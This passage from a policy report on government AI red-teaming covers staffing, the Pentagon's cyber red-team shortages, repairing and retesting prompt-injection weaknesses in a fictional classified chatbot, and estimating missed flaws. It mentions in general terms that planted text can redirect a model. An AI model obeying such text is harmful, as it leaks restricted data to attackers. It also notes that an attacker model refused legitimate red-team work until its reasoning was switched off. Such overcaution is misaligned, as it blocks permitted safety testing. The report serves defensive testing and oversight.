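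Automated red-teaming still requires human judgement. People wrote the instructions that made such a difference in the simulations by Feffer and colleagues. They also had to switch off the attacker model's reasoning, because it refused to generate attacks with reasoning on. An agency would have similar work to do on a classified network, where it would first need permission to install a capable model and then have to stop it from damaging anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the best current red-teaming as a mixture of approaches, some of them automated, and notes that red teams still sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

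### What still needs a cleared expert

The following table divides up an engagement like the one on the fictional chatbot. "Copy" means an unclassified copy filled with invented reports.

| Part of the engagement | Contractors | Volunteers | Automated tools | The agency's cleared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Draft them | No role | No role | Set the limits |
| Threat model | Help, if cleared | Suggest mistakes that users make | List known kinds of attack | Judge what a hostile service would try |
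| Building a test copy | Most of the work | No role | Generate invented reports | Approve what goes into it |
| Attacking the model | Yes | On the copy | Most routine attempts | Choose the goals and try unusual ideas |
| Attacking the software around it | Yes, if cleared | On the copy | A growing share | Supervise work near classified data |
| Checking the findings | Yes, if independent | Rarely | Sort them and remove duplicates | Judge the effect on the mission |
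| Reporting and accepting risk | Draft the report | No role | Draft the report | Rank the flaws and advise the official who signs |
| Retesting | Yes | Rarely | Most of it | Explain unexpected changes |

Cleared contractors could cover some of what the last column lists, and many agencies already rely on them. But the agency's own staff should at least choose the goals and rank the flaws. Otherwise one company could decide both how hard to look for flaws and how much they matter.

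This could save a lot of government staff time. The fictional team of five spent six weeks on the chatbot, or 30 person-weeks. If contractors and automated tools took over the machine-learning and cyber work, the agency would need to supply only a team leader for six weeks, an intelligence analyst for three and a threat analyst for one. That is ten person-weeks of government time, so the same staff could support three times as many engagements. On the earlier invented figures, testing one in ten of the defence department's AI uses would then take about ten government experts instead of 30, plus the contractors.

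Those ten would have to be very good, and people develop that skill by doing the parts of the job that the agency has handed to others. The agency could put one of its own junior testers on every contractor's team and keep a few whole engagements in-house each year. The agency would save somewhat less time, but it would have people ready to replace the ten when they left.

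## Does red-teaming lead to safer systems?

Red-teaming makes a system safer when someone fixes the flaws testers find and then checks the fixes. The nearest precedent for a shared pool of AI red-teamers is the defence department's cyber red teams, which have found serious flaws in nearly every major weapons programme they examined. But some programmes left known flaws in place for the next team to exploit, and the department has been short of testers for more than a decade. An AI pool would probably have both problems. It would also face flaws that have no complete fix, and the field has not agreed on what counts as passing a test.

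### Too few cyber red teams

Every Pentagon cyber red team needs certification from the NSA and accreditation from Cyber Command. The Pentagon's 2024 instruction also covers how to check a team's qualifications and skills (Edwards, 2024, *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams*).

Weapons programmes need red teams for tests, and military commands need them to play the enemy in large exercises, so testing and training compete for the same people. DOT&E, the operational test office, has supported red teams in these exercises under a programme that Congress ordered in fiscal 2003.

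By fiscal 2014, DOT&E was reporting that demand had begun to exceed the capacity of the staff able to portray cyber threats. The next year it examined 33 weapons and other purchasing programmes and 13 exercises. Federal News Network reported that the teams portraying attackers were too busy to keep up with real attackers' techniques. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s cyberwarriors aren’t ‘keeping pace’ with adversaries*, 26 members of the House wrote to Ash Carter, then the defence secretary, asking for certification standards that would ensure enough staff at journeyman and master levels, and for a plan to retain them.

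Congress also added to the workload by ordering the department to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019. DOT&E listed that order among the causes of a continuing shortfall in fiscal 2017. The 2028 deadline for assessing the department's major AI systems could have a similar effect on AI testers.

The shortage put the most strain on the most capable people. Defense One's *The Teams Who Test US Cyber Defenses Aren’t Being Tough Enough* (2019) quotes DOT&E's finding for fiscal 2018 that "the best teams were overscheduled and overwhelmed by workload". DOT&E also saw many master-level team members leave for commercial jobs that year, according to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon’s red team hackers need more time, personnel and money* (2019). A shared pool is especially prone to overloading its best testers, because clients who can choose will ask for them.

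In October 2018, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* also reported that, according to test officials, staff tended to leave for much higher salaries once they had gained experience. GAO cited a 2014 RAND study that found the most skilled people could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, far above the Defense Department's pay scale. DefenseScoop's *Rapid loss of talent contributing to DOD cyber shortfalls* reported that DOT&E was still describing the loss of talent to private industry in its fiscal 2022 report.

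The shortage continues. DOT&E (2026) again asked for more cyber red teams in its fiscal 2025 report, which it sent to Congress on 13 March. The report's chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* adds that cyber testers need more expertise in using AI and machine learning for attack and defence. DOT&E also planned to study which skills the department's testing workforce lacks after the recent cuts. According to GAO (2026), DOT&E was analysing its own staff and workload in June.

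DOT&E depends on these teams and has a reason to ask Congress for more, so its complaints alone would be weak evidence. But GAO heard similar accounts from the programmes and test organisations it interviewed. The inspector general found that nobody had worked out how many teams the department needed, so the size of the shortage is as uncertain for cyber red teams as for AI ones.

### Whether money would have solved it

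*Tackling DoD Cyber Red Team Deficiencies Through Systems Engineering* (2017), a paper from the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, blames the problems of the Department of Defense's red teams mostly on the lack of a structured process for defining, designing, building and sustaining them. It argues that senior officials were wrong to expect more funding to solve these problems, and warns that the existing approach was becoming a "huge money pit". The paper proposes treating all the red teams as one complex system and applying systems engineering, in which designers first establish what a system must do and then plan each part to meet those needs.

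Later findings by the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) support much of this argument. The office still lists four recommendations from its 2020 audit as open. In three of them, it asks the department to assign someone to do basic planning: determine the number of teams and their minimum staffing, set common training standards for certification, and identify the tools every team needs. Without this planning, the department could easily spend a budget increase on the wrong people. The list may overstate what remains undone, since the 2024 instruction closed some gaps in earlier guidance, as Nextgov reported.

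A company could still offer a master-level tester twice the salary, but a better process could reduce departures by giving testers a manageable schedule and time to learn. It would also show the department where higher pay would help most. The SANS paper is right that money is not enough, but the evidence on departures suggests that the department also needed to spend more on pay.

An agency setting up an AI red team could plan before it hires anyone by deciding which systems need a full engagement, estimating the hours, and writing down what each tester must be able to do. This costs little, and the cyber teams' experience suggests it is much harder to do later.

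### Flaws that the testers found twice

GAO's 2018 review provides the clearest evidence that red teams find real weaknesses. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had cyber flaws that could jeopardise their missions. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

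Programmes were less reliable at repairing the flaws. One test team found that a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the team used the same ones to take control of the system again. The programme's officials said they had identified a solution but had not put it in place, which they attributed to contractor error. Another team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified. These cases show that a red team can do its job well without making a system safer, but GAO drew them from individual test reports, so they do not show what share of flaws the department repaired overall.

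There can be good reasons for delay. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Full testing matters because a bad patch to an aircraft could kill its crew. Secrecy can slow repairs too. Air Force guidance typically classifies vulnerabilities in weapons already in service as Top Secret or higher, so the engineer best able to fix a flaw may not have permission to read about it.

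The remaining open recommendation from the 2020 audit is for US Southern Command to rank the unrepaired flaws in its red-team reports by risk, act immediately on the most serious ones, and put any it cannot fix yet in a formal plan. The command is responsible for military operations in Central and South America and the Caribbean.

DOT&E developed a more dependable approach it called "find-fix-verify". In fiscal 2019, DOT&E reported that its assessment teams told each host exactly how they had got in, offered a "Green Team" to help design repairs, and ran follow-up tests to check that the same attack no longer worked. Demand for these assessments rose so quickly that the office warned it might not have enough cyber teams to continue. Follow-up tests use the same scarce people as new engagements. If a return visit takes a fifth as long as the original job, a pool that could complete 30 engagements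 a year without retesting can complete only 25 with it, though those 25 are probably worth more than the 30 would be.

It is harder to tell how much safer the department's systems have become. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of the fiscal 2018 report, mentions improved network defences but also says that red teams had too little time to prepare a representative range of attacks. When a team fails to break in, the cause could be better defences or too little preparation. DOT&E warned that tests with an unrealistically weak enemy could give commanders false confidence. There appears to be no public comparison of similar military systems with and without red-teaming, so nobody can quantify the benefit.

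### Repairing a model

When a developer fixes an ordinary programming mistake, the red team can usually tell whether the fix worked by repeating the attack. The fictional chatbot's fault with clearance markings was this kind of mistake. Its weakness to planted text was harder to fix, because the contractor could only make the attack succeed less often.

An agency whose system has such a weakness can ask the developer to retrain the model, add a filter, or restrict what the model can access. Retraining adjusts the internal parameters that determine all the model's behaviour, so it can also change how the model handles unrelated requests, and earlier clean test results may no longer hold. A filter leaves the model unchanged but may miss an attack in unfamiliar wording. Restricting access is often the most dependable choice because it works even if the model follows an attacker's instructions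 completely. For example, a chatbot can't quote a restricted attachment if its search software is blocked from opening it.

This makes the usual labels of "open" and "fixed" misleading for AI. An agency could add a third label, "contained", and record the model version, the measures that limit the harm and the event that should trigger a retest. The finding would reopen automatically when the vendor upgraded the model. Without such a record, an official might think a flaw was gone when the agency had only tested last year's model.

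Retesting also takes more trials than people may expect. Planted text worked in 2 of 50 trials after the contractor's repairs. Suppose it had failed in all 50. An attack that really works 5.8 per cent of the time would still fail 50 times in a row about once in every 20 such tests, so the agency could not confidently rule out a rate that high. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row:

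0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Automated tools can easily run 300 trials, but the result applies only to the kinds of planted text they test, and an attacker can write something else. Even if each attempt has only a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who plants text in 100 separate pages has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### No agreed scope or pass mark

Majumdar and colleagues write that AI red-teaming lacks consensus on its scope, structure and criteria for assessing results. An agency could therefore truthfully say it had red-teamed its AI after two days of testing or after six weeks. Certificates for cyber red teams have faults, but they at least show a client that somebody has examined the team.

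Cyber testers also have a rough scale for describing attackers. The defence department's version, summarised by GAO, has four tiers. A "nascent" attacker has little organised ability and knows only what is public. A "limited" one can use public tools to attack easily accessible, unencrypted networks. A "moderate" one can use customised malware and reach more isolated networks, while an "advanced" one may run long operations that combine several sources of intelligence. The test reports that GAO reviewed mostly portrayed nascent to moderate attackers, so a reader can tell that good results in those tests are weak evidence of how a system would fare against an advanced one.

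In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* recommended specifications that would serve a similar purpose for AI. They would match each red team to the opponent it imitates and also cover the infrastructure that supports AI systems. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts took part in the interviews and workshop behind the agenda. They ranked the specifications second for cost-effectiveness, after a public collection of security tools and guidance, but not in the top ten for importance. The participants therefore seem to have regarded the specifications as good value rather than as one of the field's most urgent needs.

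Three of the agenda's contributors have a financial interest in this proposal. They work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments, and *AI Security Priorities* discloses that the recommendations could expand the company's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, where several other contributors work, had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured interested parties. The financial interest is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but anyone comparing two red-team reports can see the need for specifications without relying on it.

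In the US, DOT&E was working with the CDAO and the cyber red teams in fiscal 2023 to develop ways to assess AI. The defence department's guidance on cyber testing during development was also due to include an online appendix on AI-enabled systems in August 2025, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a department centre for cybersecurity information. This work may give testers common methods, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable in each system.

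Majumdar and colleagues suggest that people start by writing down, when they first propose an AI system, what it must never be allowed to do as well as what they want it to do. The agency with the chatbot could have decided that no analyst should ever see an attachment above their clearance, and that planted text should change a summary in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. The chatbot would then have failed its first test on both counts. Without limits set beforehand, a manager with a launch date could look at 2 successful attacks in 50 trials and decide afterwards that 4 per cent was acceptable.

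A specification that lists the attacks too narrowly could do harm, because developers would prepare for those attacks and testers would have little reason to try others. It would be safer to specify the opponent, the testers' qualifications, time and access, and the duty to retest, and let the team choose how to attack.

### Safeguard or performance

Some critics think AI red-teaming can be a performance that gives an organisation a reputation for caution without reducing much risk. Majumdar and colleagues share this concern and object that organisations call in a red team only after building the product, when it is too late to ask whether the job needed AI at all. They also think that counting clever attacks distracts people from asking what they themselves did or neglected to do that could make the system fail in real use.

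GAO found similar false confidence among weapons programme officials. Many believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cyber assessment. Officials at one agency could not support their confidence with test results and instead listed the security controls they had installed. Other officials dismissed bad results as unrealistic because the testers had been given more information than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that the extra information makes up for the testers' limited time, since a real enemy has no deadline; one team had only 41 hours with a system.

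Agencies can best answer the critics by setting tests that a system can fail and acting on the failures. A threat model written in advance commits the agency to a particular adversary, so a manager can't easily dismiss the results afterwards. A duty to repair requires the agency to respond to the findings, but Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies. The duty could therefore be to decide by a fixed date whether to repair each finding, contain it, or have a named official accept the risk in writing.

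These measures answer only part of the criticism. An agency that wants a good result can assume a weak attacker in its threat model. It can also accept a contractor's word that a flaw is fixed, which is how a programme could end up with 19 of 20 flaws still in place. Someone outside the project has to approve the threat model and see the retest. A project may also avoid the test altogether. DOT&E's action officers told GAO they feared the armed services might use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to escape some operational testing requirements.

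The criticism that red-teaming is a performance is strongest when an agency uses a single, short test to justify a launch it has already decided on, and much weaker when testers can delay the launch and return afterwards. The cyber red teams have worked under both conditions. The contrast between the unrepaired flaws in GAO's review and DOT&E's follow-up tests suggests that the outcome depends mainly on what the host is required to do with the findings.

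### Estimating what the testers missed

A red team's report lists the flaws it found, but the official deciding whether to launch also needs some idea of how many remain. GAO thought the weapon flaws known to the department were probably a small fraction of the total. Two teams working separately can produce a rough estimate by capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. The biologists mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

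Suppose two teams test a large logistics system that uses AI. The first team finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, with 12 flaws on both lists. The second team has therefore found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it is equally good at finding all the other flaws, its 24 are 40 per cent of the total:

30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60 flaws

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so an estimated 18 remain.

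The estimate is too low if some flaws are easy for both teams to find and others are hard for both. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the teams look more thorough than they are. In the invented example below, the system actually has 120 flaws, and the numbers found by both teams and by neither are averages.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
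| In the system | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| First team finds | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Second team finds | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Both teams find | 10.5 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Neither team finds | 1.5 | 76.5 | 78 |

The teams' totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 60 flaws with 18 remaining. In fact 78 remain, nearly all of them hard to find. A foreign intelligence service with years to search would look for those. The estimate also misses any flaw that neither team could have found, perhaps because nobody on either team understood military logistics.

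The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on the model and the other on the surrounding software, they may find only four flaws in common, and the formula would give 180. Chance also affects the result: an overlap of 9 would have given 80 flaws, and an overlap of 15 would have given 48. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw. Text planted in a web page and text planted in an email could count as one flaw or two. Officials should therefore treat the result as a rough guide, and usually as a minimum when both teams have searched the same parts of the system with similar tools.

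A second team is hard to staff when testers are scarce. Two teams of five working for six weeks would use 60 person-weeks instead of 30, so a pool that could test 30 systems a year with one team each could test only 15 with two. The second team would probably find more by attacking a system that nobody had tested. An agency might use two teams only for a few systems whose failure could kill people.

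For other systems, an agency could split one team into two groups for the first week and keep their notes separate until they compare results. This requires few extra resources, but people who trained together are likely to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Even so, if the groups found few of the same flaws, that would be a useful warning that the team needs more time.
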